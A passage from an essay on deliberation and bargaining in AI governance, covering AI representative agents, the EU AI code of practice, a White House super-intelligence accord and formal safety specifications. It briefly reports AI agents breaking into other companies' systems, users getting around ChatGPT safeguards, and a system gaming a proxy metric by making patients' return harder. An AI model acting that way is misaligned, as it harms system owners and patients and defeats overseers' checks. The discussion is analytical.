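People may also exaggerate their views to move the statement toward their position, since the system predicts rankings from their written opinions. Counting rankings limits how much they can gain by claiming to care intensely, but it does not remove the temptation to exaggerate. Researchers have not worked out what a participant trying to influence the statement should write, or whether people would be as honest if the statement decided something that mattered to them.

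### Agents that argue in people's place

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each interview one person and then speak for that person in a group discussion. Another agent drafts a policy and revises it after each round. The researchers hope such agents could take part in many more discussions than people have time for, including those that are technical or depend on confidential information.

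The researchers began with 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, in which language models played both the people and their representatives. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point, and the simulated people were satisfied with almost any policy written in ordinary prose. When the agents instead had to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another, real differences appeared. This supports the worry that groups find it easy to agree on a general statement because it leaves out the hard choices.

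The next experiment, with 5,947 discussions, measured each simulated person's influence by how closely the final budget matched what that person wanted. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points. The match is 100 minus half of that, or 80.

Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Stating exact numbers also helped, though less when the numbers were exaggerated. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent relied on structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference. The researchers varied the style of argument but not its quality, so this does not show that good arguments had no effect. But the effects they did find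 have little to do with who was right. A person whose agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later would get more of what they wanted.

In the last experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They discussed it with four AI agents playing other people, sent an agent to speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

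The 68% comes from the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. The other two percentages in the table follow from the effects that the paper reports, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Agent over single AI | Taking part over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
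| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

On all of these measures, people preferred an agent to the single AI. But no one in the study talked to another person, so it provides little evidence about how agents compare with a real public forum. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine that comparison. One participant said, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some change is likely even if nothing has persuaded them, because people rarely divide 100 points among four priorities the same way twice. The study had no group that answered twice and did nothing in between, so it can't separate persuasion from noise or show that people learn almost as much by letting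 an agent argue. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is better evidence. It is statistically significant and favours taking part.

Enríquez and colleagues argue that preference change, empathy and mutual justification require human engagement, so AI should help citizens deliberate but not deliberate for them. Anthis and colleagues warn that people who send an agent are not present to reconsider their own beliefs. For example, a patient's agent might agree to let 30% of decisions go unreviewed after hearing about queues, but the patient has not changed her mind and may reject that reason when she hears it. The Habermas Machine at least shows people the draft and collects their criticisms. Designers of agent discussions could similarly send each person the draft, along with the best argument against their original position, before anyone treats it as agreed.

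## The EU code of practice and the White House accord

The participants in these experiments had no power over one another, and nothing outside the study depended on what they agreed. Companies and governments that negotiate over AI do have power over one another. A company can withhold a product from a country, and a government can fine the company or promise it lenient enforcement.

In July 2025, a group of independent experts finished a code of practice to help AI companies comply with European Union law, after about nine months of work and three published drafts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments about how companies should check their own models. Unlike the code, the accord first became public as a finished text.

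### Negotiating with reasons

Elster kept arguing and bargaining apart so that he could compare them. "Deliberative Negotiation," a chapter by Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues for an American Political Science Association task force, defends a position in between. They were worried about deadlock in the US Congress and thought theorists had given negotiation a bad name by treating all of it as haggling.

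In deliberative negotiation, as they define it, the parties want different things and say so. They are fairly open about their needs and limits, give reasons the others can accept, and look for terms everyone considers fair. They don't deceive each other or exploit each other's ignorance.

This gives self-interest more legitimacy than Elster's 1986 essay, which did not count it as a reason in public debate. Mansbridge and others had argued in 2010 that people may voice their own interests while deliberating, as long as they don't use coercive power to get their way. An interest stated openly is also easier to examine than one presented as a general principle.

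Openness can also lead to better deals. Warren and colleagues give an example from the management theorist Mary Parker Follett. One reader in a library wanted a window open for air, and another wanted it closed to avoid a draught. Opening a window in the next room satisfied both. Similarly, suppose that 60 of every 100 decisions the hospital's AI system makes are routine test orders. The managers admit that delayed tests cost them the most money, and the patients admit that they are afraid of a machine sending them home. The hospital could let the test orders through without review and review everything else. The managers would get their 60%, and a person would still check every discharge.

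Most conflicts don't disappear like this. If a seller will take anything over $500,000 for a house and a buyer will pay anything under $600,000, both gain from a sale, but every extra dollar for one is a loss for the other. If they reveal these figures and settle on $550,000 because it splits the difference, they have made what Warren and colleagues call a fair compromise. They are engaged in pure bargaining if they instead hide their figures and hold out, even if they end up at the same price.

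The main real example, the US Clean Air Act of 1990, involved agreement on facts, compromise and voting strength. Scientists had already agreed on what caused acid rain, which settled part of the dispute before Congress began. When senators disagreed over whether 10 or 12 cities should trigger stricter rules for cars, one remarked that there had to be a number in between. Representative John Dingell, who opposed tougher rules, agreed to negotiate only after a test vote showed that he would lose.

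Warren and colleagues judge a negotiation by whether it includes everyone affected and whether the parties have equal power. They treat both as ideals, since no real negotiation meets them. They also measure each party's gains from the status quo instead of the disagreement point, because one party may have deliberately made the other's fallback worse. On this view, the hospital's power to deploy its system alone would give it no advantage.

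Warren and colleagues accept that people often negotiate better in private, for the reason Madison gave. Secrecy is easier to justify if the public has had a chance to debate it, has good grounds to trust the negotiators, and can be sure that someone represents each affected interest. Afterwards the negotiators should publish reasons detailed enough for others to dispute. They call this transparency in rationale, as opposed to transparency in process, which would mean opening the negotiations themselves. They cite an experiment by Jenny de Fine Licht and others in which opening the process added little legitimacy beyond what published reasons provided.

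### How the EU code came about

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models have additional duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The law leaves much of the detail open. For example, it requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how to do that well enough. The code of practice supplies the detail.

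Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, appointed them to chair four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, led the group on identifying and assessing risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies govern themselves. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert shared the group on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 participants registered, including AI companies, firms that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and campaigners.

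Work on the code began on September 30, 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on each in writing. They had about two weeks to respond to the November draft. Elster's point that time runs out applied here too, because the AI Act required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025. The chairs missed that date and published the final text on July 10.

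The part on systemic risk, which covers providers of the most advanced models, went from 16 commitments in the March draft to 10 in the final code. The chairs merged some commitments, so the count is a poor guide to how strict the code is. Signatories still have to write a framework for managing systemic risks, evaluate their models, and bring in independent outside evaluators. They may skip the outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find anyone qualified.

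*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use the code to show that they comply with the law.

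That matters more now than it did when the companies signed, because the Commission can now fine providers for breaking the duties. They took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, so its maximum on that basis would be almost $5 billion. Providers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply.

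The fine is for breaking the AI Act, not for leaving the code. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs, but must find another way to show that it meets them.

### Promises, threats and warnings

The Commission offered companies several inducements to sign. On its page about the code, it promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would get by other routes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission and others will trust signatories more because they are open about how they comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that, for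 the first year, it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

These are promises in Elster's sense, because the Commission controls whether it keeps them. The Commission has also said that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. A company could reasonably hear this as a threat, because the AI Office decides how many requests it sends, even though the statement sounds like a warning about an unavoidable consequence.

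Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, appealed directly to companies' interests. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes her as saying that the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". This gave companies a reason to sign, but it was not aimed at people who worried that the code suited companies too well.

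The companies' main threat was to refuse to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that Meta would not sign the code as it then stood, and in July he confirmed that it would not sign the final text. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. This is an argument because anyone can check it by comparing the code with the Act, although his short public statement did not go through the provisions one by one.

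Refusing to sign was a weak threat, because a company that refused would still have to obey the law. The threat would have been stronger if most of the large providers had refused together and left the code without users. But the AI Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Both sides had something to lose from that outcome, since companies would probably have had less influence over those rules than over a code they had spent months discussing, and the Commission would have had to do the experts' work under time pressure.

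Leaving the market is a stronger threat. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an upcoming model in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. A year earlier, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the law. That condition made the remark sound like a warning rather than a threat, even though leaving would have been OpenAI's decision. Altman withdrew the remark within days.

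Governments and other businesses applied pressure too. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several member states opposing adoption of the code in its draft form. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause, and Mistral became one of the first companies to say it would sign the code.

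Google signed the code despite its objections. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported Google's warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, and its concerns, including rules that might expose trade secrets or slow the approval of new models. Warren and colleagues would welcome such openly stated interests, because the other side can often address an interest once it knows what it is. The final code partly addresses the concern about trade secrets. Signatories give their detailed safety reports to the AI Office but may leave commercially sensitive material out of the summaries they publish.

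xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It conceded that part of the code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Its partial signature looks like a response to reasons, because a company that simply wanted fewer duties would hardly have accepted the chapter with the heaviest ones. But xAI may also have calculated that the safety chapter offered the most useful legal protection, while the copyright chapter would have cost it more in training data. Its conduct fits both explanations.

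### The disappearing risk of discrimination

Critics noticed at once that the code's list of systemic risks had changed. In the November draft, the chairs listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The December draft still included discrimination. Under the March draft, providers had to assess only four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The chairs moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that providers could consider.

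The change could be defended on legal grounds. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Discrimination arguably falls outside that definition, since employers were discriminating with simple hiring software long before such models existed. Other parts of the Act cover AI in hiring, credit and similar decisions, so people would still have some protection if a provider left discrimination off its list.

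Opponents could cite the same law, whose definition of systemic risk expressly covers harm to fundamental rights and whose preamble mentions models that cause harmful bias and discrimination. In late March, members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen that narrowing a law through a code was dangerous and undemocratic. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, withdrew from the drafting because it thought the code neglected threats to reliable information.

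The final text is in between. Signatories must always assess the four risks from the March draft. They must also consider a wider range, including risks to fundamental rights and to society, and decide whether any of these is systemic for their model. Discrimination is one of the examples, so a provider must now consider it but can conclude that it isn't a systemic risk for its model. The Commission's announcement of the final code, republished by the European Office of Cyprus as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, gives risks to "fundamental rights and safety" as its leading example of systemic risk.

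It is hard to say whether reasons or leverage changed the provision. The March change, which made the code less demanding for companies, came a few weeks after Meta and Google publicly attacked the code and the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. But by then the chairs had also received hundreds of comments, some of which may have made the legal argument well. The later change in the other direction followed a protest by legislators, who had both an argument based on the text and the ability to make trouble for the Commission.

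One test is whether the chairs applied the argument from "high-impact capabilities" consistently. People manipulated and discriminated against one another without advanced AI, yet manipulation stayed on the compulsory list and discrimination did not. The chairs could have defended the difference by arguing that a more capable model is likely to manipulate people better but will not necessarily discriminate more. If they relied on that argument, the change looks more like persuasion. If they did not, the general principle may have been what Elster would call an impartial equivalent, used to disguise a concession.

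The public documents don't settle why the drafts changed. The chairs introduced their drafts with notes on what had changed, but the notes don't link each change to the comments that prompted it. The documents also don't show what companies said about discrimination in meetings that most participants did not attend. If the chairs had published a table of the main objections and how they answered them, outsiders could at least have judged whether the reasons were good enough to explain the decision.

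### Who got to speak to the chairs

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the drafting had favoured big technology companies. Providers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants sent in written comments and joined large online meetings, where they could vote on which questions the chairs should answer. The groups argued that this let companies explain their positions and respond to follow-up questions, while others could not be sure that anyone read their comments.

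The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It justified them by saying that the code is mainly addressed to providers, and said that it would make minutes available to the other participants. The chairs defended themselves by pointing to the process, in which they took comments from everyone and published successive drafts for criticism. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, said that the final code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers, so the companies did not sound as if they had captured the process.

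The Commission gave a good reason to consult providers more often on some subjects. A company that has run dangerous-capability tests knows which ones are practical, and a campaigner usually doesn't. The reason is weaker for discrimination, where the people at risk know things that the provider may not. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the chairs struck the right balance, because a company can receive too much and still want more.

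By Warren and colleagues' standards, the code does fairly well on justification. The chairs published drafts, participants could object in writing, and companies and campaigners gave reasons that others could check against the Act. It does less well on inclusion. There were nearly 1,000 participants, but taking part required time and some legal knowledge, and only the providers could regularly talk to the chairs in small meetings.

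Each side also had power that the other lacked. The companies had information that the chairs needed and products that Europeans wanted, and the Commission had legal authority. Warren and colleagues count threats of sanctions and threats to leave a negotiation as coercive power, so both sides had it. The fines seem easier to defend than a threat to leave. Nobody voted to let Meta decide which models Europeans could use, whereas elected legislators adopted the fines publicly, and the fines apply to companies whether or not they sign the code.

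The promise of gentler treatment is what Warren and colleagues call a side payment, a benefit that secures someone's agreement. They find side payments more acceptable if they are public, necessary, worth what is given up for them, part of a fair deal, and justifiable to people who were not in the room. The Commission's promises were public. Lighter paperwork is easy to justify because officials can more quickly check a company that follows a familiar method. A smaller fine for the same breach is harder to justify to someone the breach harmed. The Commission can argue that a company that tried to follow the code is less to blame than one that did not, but this argument holds only if the company really tried.

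### A lunch at the White House

Much less is known about how the White House accord came about. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that it followed a private White House lunch attended by executives, cabinet officials and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Trump posted the text on Truth Social. Press accounts at the time do not say who wrote the accord, how far in advance the companies saw it, or whether any of them asked for changes. The accounts also differ on its length, which Free Press Journal gives as two pages and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives as one.

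According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company in the White House accord agrees to four layers of control. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that problems get fixed.

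Companies also agree to ensure that their models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways. This commitment followed recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to work out standards in regular meetings. An executive order that Trump signed the same day gives the government 60 days to propose a definition of "super intelligence", the term he wants officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

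No court can enforce any of this. Johnson called the accord voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison to a constitution is generous, because although the delegates in Philadelphia also met in secret, they argued for months, sent the result to the states for ratification and left notes that let historians reconstruct what happened.

Six companies signed the accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House but did not sign, and the accounts of the event give no reason.

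| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list of signatories | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Attended without signing |

Meta's two decisions are consistent with the reason it gave in Europe, since an accord without legal force doesn't create the legal uncertainty it objected to in the code. They are just as consistent with a preference for commitments that nobody can enforce. Meta could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing its external auditor's findings, which the reported terms don't require and which would put it at some disadvantage.

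### What the signatories said for it

The published text contains a little argument. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the measures are meant to give customers and the public more confidence that AI systems operate safely. The signatories added that these controls were critical whether or not they became compulsory. Someone who accepts that claim has a reason to keep the commitments even if a competitor drops them.

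The text also leaves open that the measures may one day become law. Amodei and Altman had been asking the government for guardrails, so they may have read this as a promise, while a company that wanted no regulation could have read it as a warning to behave. The warning would have been weak, since Trump favours light regulation and, when asked why the rules were not tougher, said that the AI chief executives "love" America.

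In Habermas's terms, Trump was vouching for the executives' sincerity, which has no bearing on whether four layers of control are enough. To answer on the substance, he could have explained why a company's own board should have the last word on problems that could affect people who never bought its products.

Nobody seems to have said publicly what the companies stood to gain. Perhaps they wanted to head off legislation, reassure customers after the hacking incidents, or stay on good terms with an administration whose help they need. The lunch also covered the rapid expansion of data centres, which these companies want. If they signed in return for support for data centres, that support was a side payment. The reports show that both subjects came up at the lunch but contain no evidence of an exchange. Warren and colleagues' tolerance for open self-interest is most useful here. If an executive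 had said "we want one national standard because fifty state laws would cost us too much", it would have sounded less noble, but people could then have asked whether the accord was a fair exchange for a national standard.

The accord does poorly on the conditions for closed-door talks. Reports of the meeting mention no representative of the public, of workers or of the people whose systems AI agents had broken into. Trust was low, since Americans were growing more wary of AI, and the public had not agreed to the secrecy. Three weeks earlier, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked Trump to release a different document, the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems under his executive order of June 2. The signatories objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to these systems. They also had no say over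 the accord, although the administration did publish its text.

There is little public evidence of coercion in the talks, but that may be because little about them has been published. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign without any reported penalty, which suggests that refusal was a real option. But the government buys AI systems and influences where companies can build, so it has many ways to reward companies it favors without announcing it. Companies can feel that pressure even if no official mentions it, so no published account of the lunch could rule it out.

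The accord has some advantages over the code. The companies settled it quickly, while the EU's experts needed nine months and missed their deadline. It includes Meta and Nvidia. It also makes board members responsible for problems that executives might prefer not to hear about, which could change how a company behaves even if no regulator reads the committee's reports. Finally, the signatories have agreed to keep meeting, and Warren and colleagues expect people who meet repeatedly to deal with one another more honestly, because anyone they deceive will remember it next time.

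The outcome of those meetings depends partly on who attends. The code's signatories have a similar body, a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, with published rules of procedure and a published list of members. The accord's reported terms don't provide for a government official to chair the meetings or for minutes. Six companies setting safety standards among themselves could share what they learned from their agents' break-ins, which would be useful to everyone, or they could settle on whatever all six already do. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the companies published each standard with the stricter alternatives they had rejected and their reasons.

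## Turning an agreement into a formal safety specification

The White House accord commits six companies to stop their models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways. The EU code calls for providers to consider risks to fundamental rights. People can interpret such wording case by case, but no computer can prove that a system complies with it until someone rewrites it as a formal safety specification. Whoever rewrites it decides how much of the agreement the specification preserves.

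### What a verifier proves

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Their co-author Yoshua Bengio later led one of the EU code's working groups. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a powerful system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

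Their alternative combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The simplest specification forbids a particular state. For example, the hospital could require that its AI system never discharge a patient while a blood test for sepsis is pending. A probability limit caps the likelihood of harm, for example at one serious injury per 10,000 unreviewed decisions.

A cost function adds different harms together. The hospital might count 1,000 points for a death, 100 for a serious injury and 1 for every hour a patient waits, and cap the weekly total. These weights make a serious injury as bad as 100 hours of waiting, which is the kind of comparison managers and patients were arguing about. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so a cost function needs a limit. Without one, the system would always have a reason to reduce the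 total further.

The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model covers, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it fails. Whether the proof holds in the real world depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the hospital could rely on a proof covering 100 decisions with 99% confidence. For 10,000 decisions, the guaranteed confidence falls to about 37%.

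Harm is also hard to define, so engineers often measure something easier. The hospital might count the patients who return within 30 days, but a system optimised to lower that number could do so by making it harder for patients to come back. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A constitution in ordinary language, like the one drawn from the American public's votes, comes closest to level 2, because another AI has to interpret it. A hand-written formula for one narrow property is at level 3.

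### One kind of certificate for three rules

Suppose the hospital turns its computed bargains into caps on the share of decisions that take effect without review. The table is based on assumed rates of 52,000 decisions a year and one serious injury per 10,000 unreviewed decisions.

| Cap | What produced it | Unreviewed decisions a year | Expected serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.577 | Neither side could act alone | 30,000 | 3.0 |
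| 0.667 | The hospital could deploy alone | 34,700 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | An audit, or a threatened lawsuit | 26,000 | 2.6 |

A verifier can certify a system against any of these caps by comparing its behaviour with a number, whether that number came from a threat or a reason. All three rules also meet the injury limit, because that limit applies to each decision, not the yearly total. A proof that the system stays below 0.5 also proves that it obeys the other two caps.

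The caps are easy to verify because they concern only what the system does. The injury limit is closer to what patients care about but much harder to verify, because proving it requires a model of what happens to patients afterwards. A hospital that wanted a quick certificate would therefore choose the caps.

Verification probably helps bargaining more than argument, because a bargain depends on credible promises. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some nuclear treaties succeeded because each country could check the others' compliance. With a certificate, patients would not have to trust the hospital to keep to 50%. A similar guarantee might have helped Mounier, who may have doubted in 1789 that three radical deputies could deliver their votes. But a party could also use a certificate to prove that its system will carry out a threat.

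### Who sets the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system says that society's criteria for acceptable risk "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but they concentrate on the technical side and give no procedure for the deliberation. They argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier, since regulators and outsiders can examine a precise rule and the assumptions behind it. This is an advantage over a secret training process, but it helps outsiders challenge an assumption in the world model more than it helps them learn why the limit is 0.5 and not 0.4.

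The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) went further. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched with £59 million of backing, set out to build "gatekeepers", systems that would check other AI systems against formal specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for research on how society should govern such systems. It treated "qualitative deliberation facilitation", which would help people discuss specifications and acceptable risks, as a separate problem from "quantitative bargaining solutions", which would deal with irreconcilable differences. ARIA funded six teams from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and philosophy.

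The programme has since changed direction. In late 2025 it dropped a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default and would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, he is now technical adviser, and cybersecurity has become the main field of application. A planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

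In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims mainly to give society better verification tools. Ammann still calls for ways to let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and for bargaining solutions that can aggregate their preferences even when information about those preferences is incomplete. Success would mean specifications close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection".

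That standard is closer to argument than to bargaining, which takes people's wants as given. The thesis does not explain how the two methods fit together or what should count as each party's fallback. It does describe specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to a baseline system that does nothing. For the hospital, "nothing" could mean that patients wait for a doctor or that the hospital hires more doctors, and a system could pass against the first baseline but fail against the second.

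The move to cybersecurity leaves these questions largely untested, because most people agree that a password system should keep strangers out. The programme's work on medicine supply chains came closer to a real conflict of interests. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 industry professionals to build its models and choose applications, but ARIA's description does not mention patients.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective decisions throughout development, starting with whether to build the system at all. A specification for the hospital's system assumes that it should be built. They expect the public to need deliberation to form its preferences, since few people are experts in machine learning. They would let a deliberative council, with expert advice, decide how much weight each group gets. But their analysis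 is mainly about aggregating preferences once people have them.

### What the formula leaves out

An official who inherits only a cap of 0.5 would not know why the parties agreed to it or what would lead them to reconsider it. Suppose new software halves the cost of errors. If the audit produced the cap, the hospital's utility becomes x − x²/4 and the bargain moves to about 54%. If the lawsuit produced it, the cost of errors played no part in the deal, so the cap should stay the same. If instead the patients lose in court, the cap should change only if the lawsuit produced it.

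Turning an agreement into a single specification also erases dissent. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over several. They suggest this because people find it hard to write an adequate specification, but it could also represent disagreement. Suppose the hospital keeps the original demands for caps of 60%, 20% and 10%. A system that must satisfy all three can let only 10% of decisions through, so the most cautious group wins. If the three demands instead have equal weight, a system that lets 20% through satisfies the specification with probability two-thirds. This weighting amounts to a vote, but it keeps a record that some people lost.

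Some reasons can go into the world model. For example, the claim that errors cost the hospital money is factual, and staff can check it against the accounts. Ammann wants monitors that check, while a system runs, whether observations still fit the mathematical model. The hospital could use one to raise an alarm when the cost of errors falls well below the audit's estimate. She also wants proof databases that keep abandoned attempts and record the source of each change. Similar records could preserve the reasons for a rule and the objections to it.

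Moral reasons are harder to preserve in a formal specification. The patients want someone who can tell them why the system sent them home. The hospital could specify that a clinician must reply to 99% of complaints within two days, and a verifier could check this, but a clinician could comply by answering every complaint with the same form letter.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date on a rule makes people return to the reasons for it, and an AI system can have an expiry date too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier and more reliable. They add that shutting down can itself be dangerous, so a system may need a trustworthy backup. The hospital could check both the system and the rule on the same date.

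The drafters then have to decide what happens if the parties cannot agree on a new rule, because that outcome becomes the disagreement point for the next negotiation. Suppose a 50% cap is about to lapse, and the hospital and the patients have the preferences they had before the audit.

| If the parties do not renew the rule | Agreed share at renewal |
|---|---|
| The system switches off | 58% |
| The hospital may run it as it likes | 67% |
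| The 50% cap stays until they replace it | 50% |

In the last case, every change would leave one side worse off than under the old cap, so that side would refuse. Such a review clause would change nothing unless someone changed their mind. Expiry can also let one side win without persuading anybody. Opponents of the US federal assault weapons ban, which Congress passed in 1994, only had to prevent its renewal for it to lapse in 2004.

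A better clause would name the events that trigger a review and require the parties to respond to the recorded reasons. For the hospital, the triggers might be a new audit or a winter when queues grow. Neither side would have to wait for the review date, although each would have reason to dispute whether a trigger had occurred.

### Drawing an argument as a graph

Formal argumentation offers a way to store reasons that a computer can process. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments in a dispute survive from nothing more than a list of which ones attack which others. In his scheme, a set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. The hospital's dispute might contain four:

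| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Review: a clinician should check every discharge, so that someone can answer for it | Speed |
| Speed: patients die in queues, so the system should handle routine discharges alone | Review |
| Trial: in the hospital's trial, reviews did not lengthen the queues | Speed |
| Season: the trial took place in summer, when queues are short anyway | Trial |

If people have made only the arguments for Review and Speed, each defends itself against the other and the graph shows a stalemate. Then someone reports the trial. Trial attacks Speed and nothing attacks Trial, so Speed is rejected and Review is accepted. When someone points out the season, Trial is rejected and the stalemate returns.

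Trevor Bench-Capon, another computer scientist, added values in 2003. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Patients who rank accountability above speed will therefore accept Review despite Speed's attack, and managers with the opposite ranking will accept Speed. Bench-Capon has every audience rank facts above values, so Trial defeats Speed even for the managers. Both audiences accept Review while Trial stands, but they split again once Season defeats Trial.

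A hospital that kept this graph beside its cap would know that the agreement depended on one trial and that a winter trial would test it. The graph also shows which disagreements evidence could settle. But people still have to decide whether Season undermines Trial, and Dung's method ignores how strong an attack is. An unanswered argument survives, so a company with more staff could win by adding arguments faster than patients can reply.

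### Preferences built from reasons

In a model published in 2013 by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options she treats as reasons and on how she weighs combinations of those properties. Discussion can change which properties she considers, while her weighing stays the same. Dietrich and List proved that preferences fit this model if they meet two conditions, provided that the possible sets of reasons form a suitable family. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same relevant properties. Second, her preference between two options must not change when she starts to care about a property that neither has.

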